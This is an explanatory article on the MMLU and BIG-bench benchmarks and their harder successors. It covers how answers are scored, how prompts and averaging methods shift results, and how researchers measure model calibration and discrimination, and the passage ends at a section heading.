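# MMLU and BIG-bench as measures of broad capability and as tests of language model calibration

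## What do these tests measure, and what is calibration?

MMLU and BIG-bench are two tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. MMLU, short for Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, released in 2020. BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, is a suite of more than 200 tasks, released in 2022. Researchers have used both to track how much models can do and to compare models with people. They have also used them to study calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right.

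### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model typically has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, after the words "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with smaller amounts for thousands of other tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The software then picks one token, either the most likely or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

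These probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text, and at each position they adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. A model with only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, including instructions. If given a question, it may produce an answer, but it may also produce another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

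Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, its large base model from 2020. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. However, the procedure lowered scores on some existing benchmarks until the researchers mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training.

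Post-training also changes a model's token probabilities, because it makes the answers that people prefer more likely. Calibration studies often use these probabilities to measure confidence, so a finding about a base model's confidence may not hold for an assistant built from it.

### Benchmarks, accuracy and prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. A score of 60% is therefore 35 points above chance on a four-option test but only 10 points above it on a yes-or-no test. Averaging over tasks with different chance levels can hide this difference. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point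 out in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that 8 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-bench, have only two possible answers, so random guessing scores well on them.

Guessing can account for much of a low score on a multiple-choice test. If a test-taker knows a share *k* of the answers on a four-option test and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, which corresponds to a *k* of about 25%. The formula is crude because partial knowledge often lets a test-taker rule out one or two options.

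Scores also depend on the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, set out the terms still in use. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the question, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question. The model's internal numbers stay fixed in both cases, so the examples are only text for the model to continue. The few-shot format suits base models well. For example, a few-shot MMLU prompt might show a solved problem about how many numbers there are from 25 to 100, then a new problem, then the word "Answer:", so that the most likely continuation is a letter.

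GPT-3 scored 37.7% on MMLU with no examples in the prompt and 43.9% with five, so a benchmark score is incomplete without its prompt format. The format also affects comparisons with people. Brown and colleagues thought that giving one example, or sometimes none, made the comparison fairest, but they conceded that even a person may be unsure what format the answer should take when given an instruction without examples.

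### Why researchers wanted broader tests

The standard tests before MMLU were much narrower. GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) consists of nine tasks on English sentences, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative, whether two questions mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another. By early July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, against 87.1 for non-expert humans. In response, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks. They chose problems that most college-educated English speakers could solve and excluded anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as medical notes. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE in less than 18 months, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

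In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues argued that models were still far below people in overall language understanding, so the tests on which models matched people had to be missing something important. In particular, hardly any benchmark measured what models had learned about law, medicine or physics, even though developers were training them on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites. They noted that the popular commonsense tests covered abilities that almost every child has.

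Few-shot prompting made the broader tests practical by removing the need for large training sets. GLUE and SuperGLUE supply training examples for their tasks, including 393,000 for one task, and researchers normally trained a model on a task before testing it. That approach limits a benchmark to tasks with plenty of data. It also lets a model exploit accidental patterns in the data, and Brown and colleagues warned that a nominally human-level score obtained this way may exaggerate real ability. With few-shot prompting, Hendrycks and colleagues could include professional law, for example, even though fewer than 5,000 practice questions for the American multistate bar exam were available.

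MMLU is a set of 15,908 four-option questions that range from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. It is meant to measure the knowledge and problem-solving ability that a model acquires from training on general text, without special preparation for the exam. Most models in 2020 scored close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, while the best models of early 2026 score about 95%.

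BIG-bench grew out of a similar dissatisfaction, but its organisers invited anyone to submit a task instead of using one exam format. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022), a news report on the release, describes 204 tasks on subjects from linguistics and software development to social bias, none of which the models of the time could fully solve. The name refers to Alan Turing's "imitation game", the original Turing test. The organisers wanted to extrapolate what future models would be able to do, and they hoped that a steady flow of new tasks would keep the benchmark useful for longer than its predecessors. By February 2025, however, Kazemi and colleagues reported that the leading models scored so high on both BIG-bench and BIG-Bench Hard that the scores no longer distinguished between them.

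### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. Researchers can read this from the token probabilities or ask the model to state a number. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated at the 70% level if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only 40% of those days, the forecaster is overconfident about rain. A single day cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because it should rain after one in five forecasts of a 20% chance. Likewise, of all the answers to which a language model gives 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that nobody should trust a model's prediction unless the model is calibrated.

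Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities on the days when it rains. Researchers call this property discrimination, or sensitivity.

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A is equally confident in every answer, while Model B is much less sure of some answers than of others.

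| | Answers | Confidence in each | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, all answers | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| Model B, surer answers | 60 | 90% | 54 | 6 |
| Model B, less sure answers | 40 | 40% | 16 | 24 |

Both models have an accuracy of 70% and are perfectly calibrated, so a leaderboard would show a tie. But suppose a user has time to check 40 of the 100 answers by hand. With Model A, the user has to pick answers at random and catches about 12 of the 30 errors. With Model B, the user can check the 40 doubtful answers and catches 24.

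Scoring by accuracy can reward guessing when admitting uncertainty would be more useful. If Model B replied "I don't know" to the 40 doubtful questions, its wrong answers would fall from 30 to 6, but its score would also fall, from 70% to 54%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks have this flaw. They reward a model that always guesses over an otherwise similar model that admits uncertainty, like school exams that give no credit for a blank.

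A model can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) stresses. If Model B reported 99% and 85% instead of the 90% and 40% in the table, its less confident answers would still be the right ones to check first, but a user who trusted the 85% would be badly misled. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination. Developers can frequently rescale confidence after training, whereas better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025).

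Real models differ as A and B do. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions each and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash tied at 95.1% accuracy. Cacioli measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A above would score 0.5, meaning its confidence gives no information about which answers are right, and Model B would score about 0.79. Opus 4.6 scored 0.81, and no Gemini model exceeded 0.77. The gap is modest, and it rests on few wrong answers because accuracy was about 95%.

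Other work has found larger gaps on other tasks. In *System Switch* (2026), five models with accuracies between 54% and 60% had AUROC values from 0.60 to 0.89. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compared four small models across 224,000 trials with factual questions and found that accuracy did not predict how informative a model's confidence was. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but they do show that one cannot infer the quality of a model's confidence from its accuracy alone.

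Users usually see a model's text but not its probabilities, and probabilities they don't see cannot help them decide what to check, however well calibrated they are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) therefore treats a model's confidence on MMLU questions separately from the confidence of the people who rely on its answers.

### Three separate claims

People attach three claims to results on MMLU and BIG-bench, and each needs its own evidence.

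The claim that a model knows a lot requires accuracy well above chance across many subjects. It also requires some reason to think that the questions represent those subjects fairly and that the model did not memorise the answers in training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, while users care much more about whether a system can do mathematics than about its score on a mathematics benchmark.

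Comparing a model with people requires a human score on the same questions, and the result depends on which people are chosen. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, above the 34.5% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for crowd workers without special training but far below the roughly 90% that they estimated for experts.

Testing the claim that a model knows when it is wrong requires a confidence value for every answer, which an ordinary table of accuracies doesn't include. Here "knows" means that confidence is statistically related to correctness, and it doesn't imply self-awareness. This claim is independent of the other two. A model that guessed at random on MMLU and gave every guess 25% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, even though it had learned nothing about any of the 57 subjects and scored below the crowd workers.

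## What is in MMLU, and how is an answer scored?

Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU from 15,908 existing questions, which graduate and undergraduate students collected by hand from free online sources. Many are practice questions for tests such as the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American universities use in graduate admissions, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or accompany Oxford University Press books. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a multiple-choice format because free-form answers are hard to grade and have no standard measure of quality.

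The 57 subjects fall into four groups: humanities, social sciences, science and mathematics (STEM), and "other", which includes medicine, business and general facts. Some fields appear at more than one level. For example, High School Psychology has questions like those in American high school Advanced Placement exams, while Professional Psychology uses practice questions for the psychologists' licensing exam. Coverage within a subject can be narrow. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), a later audit of the questions, traced most of College Biology to one GRE practice test and most of International Law to one textbook.

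In an easy question from Elementary Mathematics, 30 people will play basketball in teams of five, and the test-taker has to say how to find the number of teams. The correct option is to divide 30 by 5, and the wrong options are to add, multiply or subtract. In a much harder question from Professional Medicine, a 33-year-old man has had thyroid surgery for cancer. The surgeons tied off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck, and his blood calcium is now low. The test-taker has to say which damaged vessel caused the low calcium. The answer is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, an artery at the base of the neck. To work this out, the test-taker has to know that the parathyroid glands regulate calcium, that they sit beside the thyroid, and that this branch supplies them with blood.

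MMLU has three sets of questions. The development set has five questions per subject, 285 in all, which serve as solved examples in few-shot prompts. Researchers can use the validation set of 1,540 questions to choose settings, and the test set produces the reported score. The paper gives 14,079 test questions, but its three sets add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total. Later studies, including *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024), use 14,042 test questions. Stanford AIMS's *MMLU* page counts only 13,937 distinct question texts among these. None of these discrepancies could change a score by more than a fraction of a point.

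Each subject has at least 100 test questions, which is more than most exams for people have but too few for a precise score. If a model gets about half the questions right, the standard error of its score is 5 points on 100 questions, compared with about 0.4 points on the whole test. Small differences between models on a single subject may therefore be due to chance.

### Scoring by the probability of a letter

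In the original method, the prompt opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions, with answers, about a named subject. The five development questions for that subject come next, each with its four options and the correct letter. These are the same for every test question in the subject. The test question and its options follow, and the prompt ends with "Answer:".

The scoring program then looks up the model's probabilities for four possible next tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. The model gets one point if that letter is correct and zero otherwise.

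Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities after the basketball question, where B is correct:

| Next token | Probability | Share among the four letters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 6% | 10% |
| D | 21% | 35% |
| "Divide" | 35% | not counted |
| All other tokens | 5% | not counted |

B has the highest probability of the four letters, so the model gets the point. It would get the same point if B had 99%. The difference doesn't affect accuracy, but it matters in calibration studies, which often rescale the four probabilities to add up to 100%, as in the last column, and treat the highest as the model's confidence, which is 50% here.

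The most likely next token in this example is "Divide", the first word of the correct option, rather than a letter. If the model wrote out its most likely answer, a program that expected a letter would mark it wrong. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and compares them publicly, gives a similar example in its post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* and notes that restricting the choice to four letters may help weaker models too much. The solved examples in the prompt make non-letter answers less common.

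### Other ways to score the same questions

An evaluator can instead let the model write its answer and check whether it wrote the right letter. This works for commercial models whose providers do not reveal token probabilities. The evaluator can also compare the probabilities of the full answers, such as "B. Divide 30 by 5 to find 6 teams", by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each.

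Full-answer scoring favours short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of an option's tokens. If an option has two tokens and the model gives each 50%, the product is 25%. If another option has eight tokens and the model gives each 80%, the product is about 17%, although every token in it was more predictable. Evaluators can correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. The longer option then scores higher, so which answer counts as most probable depends on the scoring method the evaluator chooses.

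Hugging Face investigated these methods after users noticed that its leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA models much lower MMLU scores than Meta had published. It ran three existing evaluation programs on the same questions, each with five solved examples. The programs' prompts also differed slightly, for instance in whether they named the subject.

| Model | Letter probabilities | Written letter | Full answer |
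|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The two letter methods agree closely for these models, but full-answer scoring lowers LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points, putting it behind Falcon-40B. It also raises GPT-NeoX-20B's score from near chance to 33.3%, probably because that model had learned something about the subjects but could not reliably connect an answer to its letter. Hugging Face later switched its leaderboard to a version of the program that matched the original method.

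Letter scoring also has a weakness, because a model may favour a particular letter or position. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this on 11 open models by moving the correct answer to the same position in every question. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, normally scored 41.8% without examples. Its score rose to 66.4% when the correct answer was always A and fell to 23.4% when it was always D. The larger Yi-34B varied less, between 66.2% and 78.1%. The real test mixes the positions, so these preferences partly cancel out in the average, but they still add errors unrelated to knowledge of the subject.

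The same researchers tried cloze scoring, which hides the options and scores each answer separately as a continuation of the question. This nearly eliminates the preference for particular letters, but models tend to score poorly, and the test is no longer really multiple choice. As a compromise, they recommended showing the model all the options but comparing the probabilities of the answer texts, adjusted for length. Most evaluators still score by letter. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) scored 80 base models by the most likely letter, with no examples in the prompt, and *Project Greenhouse* (2026) also used the most likely letter, with five examples.

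Evaluators of assistants often let the model reason in writing before it answers, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. The solved examples then include reasoning, and the model writes several sentences that end in something like "the answer is (B)". A program finds that phrase and extracts the letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared this method with direct answers in *MMLU-Pro*, which introduced a harder version of the test. On MMLU itself, reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 87.2% to 88.7%, left GPT-4 Turbo's almost unchanged and lowered that of the smaller Llama 3 8B from 66.6% to 62.7%. Most MMLU questions apparently depend more on recalling facts than on working through steps.

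### Prompts, averages and comparability

Developers usually report a single MMLU score, but they do not all produce it in the same way. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang give the example of Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra. Google compared the model's 90.04%, obtained with an elaborate form of chain-of-thought prompting, with GPT-4's 86.4%, obtained with an ordinary five-example prompt. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

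HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. For its MMLU leaderboard, Mai and Liang used all 57 subjects, with the same five examples per subject for every model. They asked the models to answer with a letter, and they published every prompt and answer so that others could check the results. They kept the prompt the same as far as possible, but Claude 3, for example, replied in full sentences until they added an instruction to give only a letter.

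HELM's scores differed from the developers' by up to 5 points. GPT-4 scored 82.4% instead of the reported 86.4%, and Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% instead of 78.5%. All eight closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, scored below their published figures, while 16 of the 17 open models scored within 2 points of theirs. Companies may have chosen prompts that suited their own models, or HELM's format may have worked poorly for commercial assistants. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but a lead of two or three points between scores from different developers is weak evidence that one model is better.

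The wording of the prompt affects scores even when one evaluator does all the testing. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that a model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by almost 11. Alzahrani and colleagues found that removing the subject name, or writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely changed the ranking of the models. But replacing the answer letters with unfamiliar symbols, or changing the scoring method, moved some models several places, and as many as eight.

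The method of averaging also affects the score because the subjects differ greatly in size. Professional Law has 1,534 test questions and Moral Scenarios has 895, while Medical Genetics has only 100. If every question has equal weight, Professional Law and Moral Scenarios together make up 17% of the score. If every subject has equal weight, they make up 3.5%.

For example, suppose a model gets 50% on Professional Law and Moral Scenarios and 90% on each of the other 55 subjects. Its average over questions is 83.1%, but its average over subjects is 88.6%. Both are valid, but the first describes performance on a randomly chosen question from this collection, which contains a lot of American law, while the second gives law and genetics equal weight. Alzahrani and colleagues average over questions, as many evaluators do. Confusingly, the same model can also have two different MMLU scores from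 the same project, because another Stanford leaderboard, HELM Lite, uses only five of the 57 subjects.

### The first results

In 2020, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would give, although the largest of them had 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. This jump made it look as if models could do the test only at large scale.

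UnifiedQA scored 48.9% with only 11 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it further on other question-answering datasets, though not on MMLU. Even a version with 60 million parameters scored 29.3%. Training on question answering could evidently make up for a much smaller size. The comparison with GPT-3 was not entirely even, since Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 by its letter probabilities and UnifiedQA by matching the text it wrote to the closest option.

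| | Humanities | Social sciences | STEM | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 40.8% | 50.4% | 36.7% | 48.8% | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 45.6% | 56.6% | 40.2% | 54.6% | 48.9% |

GPT-3's accuracy varied widely between subjects. It scored 69% on US Foreign Policy but 26% on College Chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Its results also didn't follow the order in which people learn, since it scored 47.4% on College Medicine but only 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 picked up facts more easily than procedures. It could list the order of operations when prompted, but it gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2.

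Law was another weak subject, and specialised training helped only a little. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on about 2,000 additional law questions, and it scored 32.8% on Professional Law. Also training it on 1.6 million legal case summaries raised the score to 36.1%. The researchers doubted that making models larger would be enough to solve the test, partly because people have written far less about specialised subjects than about everyday life.

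Scores rose quickly, with GPT-4 reaching 86.4% in March 2023, and then levelled off. According to Wang and colleagues, the leading models of early and mid-2024 mostly scored between 86% and 87%. Scores levelled off partly because some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong, which limits how high even a perfect test-taker could score.

### What MMLU-Pro changed

Wang and colleagues designed MMLU-Pro so that strong models would again get different scores. They first merged the 57 subjects into 14 broader ones. Then they gave the questions to eight small open models and removed the 5,886 questions (42%) that more than four of the models answered correctly. This removed more than half of the history and psychology questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions.

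The researchers added harder problems from a science website and two existing collections of university-level questions. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. Experts checked the answers, then reviewed the supposedly wrong options that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had flagged as possibly right. The test has 12,032 questions. Because the experts removed some options, 17% of the questions have fewer than ten, and random guessing should score about 11%.

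GPT-4o's score with direct answers fell from 87.2% on MMLU to 53.5% on MMLU-Pro, a drop of almost 34 points. By the simple formula for blind guessing, going from four options to ten would have lowered its score by only about 2.5 points. The rest of the drop must come from harder questions and more tempting wrong options.

Reasoning also helps much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro, to 72.6%, compared with 1.5 points on MMLU. The standard method for MMLU-Pro is therefore a prompt with five examples that include worked reasoning. If the scoring program cannot find a letter in the model's text, it picks an option at random, so a model can lose points by ignoring the requested format. *Project Greenhouse* instead scores base models on MMLU-Pro by the probabilities they assign to the answer letters, so its results are not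 comparable with scores that allow reasoning.

In 2024, MMLU-Pro separated models better than MMLU did. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by about 1 point on MMLU but by 9 points on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro was also less sensitive to prompt wording, and its scores typically changed by about 2 points across 24 prompts.

### Scores in late 2026

Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*, ran six recent models on both tests in October 2026.

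| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.8% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The best model scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro in 2024, and models have since closed most of the gap to a perfect score. The six models' scores span 9.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 6.9 on MMLU, so MMLU-Pro now separates them only slightly better. The order also differs, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash last on MMLU but fourth on MMLU-Pro.

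Small differences in this table may reflect the test procedure, since each model had only one run. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.6% here, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 95.1% in Cacioli's study. That study used a different prompt and fewer questions, so the lower score is no reason to think the newer model knows less.

Li and colleagues focused mainly on Jev, a specialised model that picks one of the given options without generating text. Jev scored 91.3% on MMLU, 1.2 points below the median of the six general models, and 82.3% on MMLU-Pro, 5.8 points below their median. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the gap was 17.7 points. A model that writes out no reasoning steps can therefore nearly match leading models on MMLU, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning adds little to MMLU scores.

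## What is in BIG-bench and its harder successors?

BIG-bench's 204 tasks come from 450 authors, by Kearns's count, and unlike MMLU's questions, they have no common format. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article on the release, describes four of them. In one, the model reads a chess position written out as text and has to find the single winning move. In another, it has to name the film that a row of emojis stands for. In the third, it plays a role in a mock courtroom trial, and the fourth is a set of multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology.

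The organisers selected tasks by ten criteria. For example, a task had to make sense to people, be unsolvable by the models of the time, and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". The mythology questions fit the last criterion poorly, since a model trained on enough web pages about the myths could answer them from memory.

MMLU mostly tests what a model learned in training, such as which artery supplies the parathyroid glands. Many BIG-bench tasks instead put everything the model needs in the question. For example, suppose Ana has a red ball, Ben a blue one and Cal a green one. Ana and Ben swap, then Ben and Cal swap. Ben now has the green ball, which a model has to work out from the swaps rather than recall. But MMLU also includes mathematics problems, and BIG-bench includes tests of factual knowledge.

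MMLU's 57 subjects roughly follow what universities and professional bodies examine, so its average resembles an overall exam mark. BIG-bench's average is harder to interpret because its tasks are the ones that volunteers proposed and the organisers accepted, rather than a sample from a defined list of human abilities.

### Averaging unlike tasks

BIG-bench uses a normalised score, which puts tasks with different chance levels on a common scale before averaging. The second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard did the same for BIG-Bench Hard. As *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) explains, it rescaled accuracy on each subtask so that chance became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 100, then averaged the results. The formula is

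normalised score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance),

with accuracy and chance in per cent. The best model in the original BIG-bench study got about 76% on the mythology questions, which have a chance level of 25%. That gives a normalised score of 68. The same accuracy is worth less on a task with two options and more on a task with eleven.

| Options | Chance | Accuracy | Normalised score |
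|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 52 |
| 4 | 25% | 76% | 68 |
| 11 | 9% | 76% | 74 |

Low scores are easy to misread without this correction. The BIG-bench researchers tested Google's BIG-G models on multiple-choice tasks, with three solved examples in each prompt. Average accuracy was nearly 33% for a model with a few million parameters and about 42% for one with more than a hundred billion. The smaller model may have been doing little more than guessing, but we can't tell from the 33% alone.

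Normalisation corrects for guessing but not for difficulty. A score of 50 counts the same on an easy task as on a hard one, although it is a greater achievement on the hard one. In an earlier analysis of the leaderboard's data, Kearns found that a question's subtask helped predict whether models would answer it correctly, even after normalisation.

### Selecting tasks that models failed

BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of 23 BIG-bench tasks that Suzgun and colleagues chose in 2022. Kearns describes three filters:

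- The task had to have more than 100 examples.
- It had to be simple to score, either as multiple choice or by an exact match with the correct answer.
- No language model had yet scored higher on it than the average human rater, meaning the average of the people whom the BIG-bench team had asked to do the task.

The researchers then randomly sampled up to 250 questions from each task, for a total of 6,511. In Boolean Expressions, the model works out whether a formula such as "not True or True" is true or false. Snarks tests whether it can detect sarcasm, and Geometric Shapes tests whether it can identify the shape that a piece of drawing code produces.

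Some papers, including *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), count 27 tasks instead of 23. They use the same questions but count each of the three levels of complexity in Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects as a separate task. The choice affects the average because these two tasks, with 750 questions each, make up 23% of a score that weights every question equally but only 9% of one that weights the 23 tasks equally.

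The filters limit what a score on BIG-Bench Hard means. The requirement for simple scoring excludes open-ended tasks such as the mock trial. The comparison with human raters excludes every task on which a model had already beaten the average rater, so scores on the remaining tasks are weak evidence of performance on BIG-bench as a whole. Existing models in 2022 trailed the average rater on all 23 tasks because the tasks were selected that way.

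Selecting tasks that models failed also selects some on which they were just unlucky. On a task with 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 65% will often score between 60% and 70%. If the average rater scored 67%, the task might be selected after one run but not after another. On tasks selected because of an unlucky run or a poorly suited prompt, models would tend to score higher on a second test without having improved.

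Models of one period did badly on all 23 tasks, but the reasons could differ. A model might fail to detect sarcasm because it misses the tone, and fail to evaluate Boolean formulas because it loses track of the steps. A rise in the overall score does not show which weakness has shrunk.

### What step-by-step reasoning changed

Many of the tasks were hard mainly because models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test with solved examples that included written reasoning, OpenAI's Codex beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks, and Google's PaLM did so on 10.

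The swapping example shows why this helps. A model that has to name Ben's ball immediately must work through both swaps while computing a single token. If it first writes "After the first swap, Ana has blue and Ben has red", it can read that line when it works out the second swap. Each step is then easy, and a longer chain of swaps only requires more lines. Written reasoning helps much less on MMLU, because intermediate steps are of little use to a model that doesn't know the relevant fact.

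Some of these puzzles remain hard for open models that answer directly. *Don't Train It, Write It*, a study in which an AI agent edits models' weights, used the leaderboard's method, which compares the probabilities of the answer options without letting the model reason first. It covered six subtasks: three sizes of the shuffled-objects puzzle, Boolean formulas, following directions (Navigate), and working out who is lying (Web of Lies). Perfect answers on all six would have raised the normalised average over 24 subtasks by 21.4 points for a Qwen model and 22.5 for a Gemma model. Six of 24 subtasks can add at most 25 points to that average, so the two models' normalised scores on these puzzles averaged about 15 and 10 out of 100.

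A BIG-Bench Hard score therefore depends heavily on whether the model is allowed to write out its reasoning. The leaderboard's scores come from tests that don't allow this, while developers often do allow it in their own tests. For example, *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on a model called Metis-1.6, uses a prompt with three solved examples that show the reasoning.

### Why a harder version replaced it

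By February 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and were close to perfect on many of its tasks. Kazemi and colleagues also objected that random guessing scores high on it. Kearns lists the number of answer options for 19 of the tasks as they appeared on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and random guessing would average about 30% given those numbers.

Some tasks also had shortcuts that let a model find the right answer without the skill the task was supposed to test. Geometric Shapes uses SVG, a format for web graphics, in which "M" moves an imaginary pen and "L" draws a straight line. A typical path might be "M 10,10 L 50,10 L 30,40 L 10,10". Picturing the shape requires following the coordinates from point to point, but Kazemi and colleagues noticed that three "L" commands meant a triangle. A model could therefore get the answer by counting letters, so a high score on this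 task is weak evidence of spatial reasoning.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a new, harder one. The skills involved include making deductions with many steps, tracking objects and time through long texts, and learning new rules from examples, according to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026). Each task has 200 questions except one on ambiguous pronouns, which has 120, for a total of 4,520. Random guessing gets 8.4% of the questions right.

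Kazemi and colleagues tested each draft task on two reference models and made it harder until both scored below 70%. This guaranteed room for improvement at the start, but it also fitted the difficulty to those two models. A task that exploits a weakness specific to them could be much easier for another developer's model or for their own successors.

### The harmonic mean

Kazemi and colleagues wanted a summary score that rewards models for doing reasonably well on every task, so they used the harmonic mean instead of the ordinary mean. The harmonic mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. If a model scores 90% on one task and 10% on another, the reciprocals, 1/90 and 1/10, add up to 1/9. Two divided by 1/9 is 18, so the harmonic mean is 18%, while the ordinary mean is 50%. A model that scored 50% on both tasks would get 50% by either method.

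A score of zero would make the calculation impossible, because zero has no reciprocal. The researchers therefore add one percentage point to every accuracy first, which gives 19.6% for the scores of 90% and 10%.

The harmonic mean is extremely sensitive to a model's worst tasks. Suppose a model scores 90% on 22 of the 23 tasks and zero on the last. Its ordinary mean is 86%, but its adjusted harmonic mean is 18.5%. If it then gets ten of the 200 questions on the last task right, the harmonic mean rises to 56%. This sensitivity is useful for someone who needs a model without serious gaps. But it can make the score misleading as a measure of progress, because a few more correct answers on one task can move it more than large gains on all the others.

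In early 2025 the best general-purpose model had a harmonic mean of 9.8%, and the best model specialised for reasoning had 44.8%. Random guessing would give 2.4%. The abstract of the paper's later published version instead reports the ordinary accuracies, 23.9% and 54.2%. Both pairs describe the same tests, so a reader who compares 9.8% from one paper with 23.9% from another could mistake the change of metric for progress. The general-purpose model's harmonic mean is less than half its ordinary accuracy, which indicates that its performance was very uneven across the tasks.

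### Low scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard

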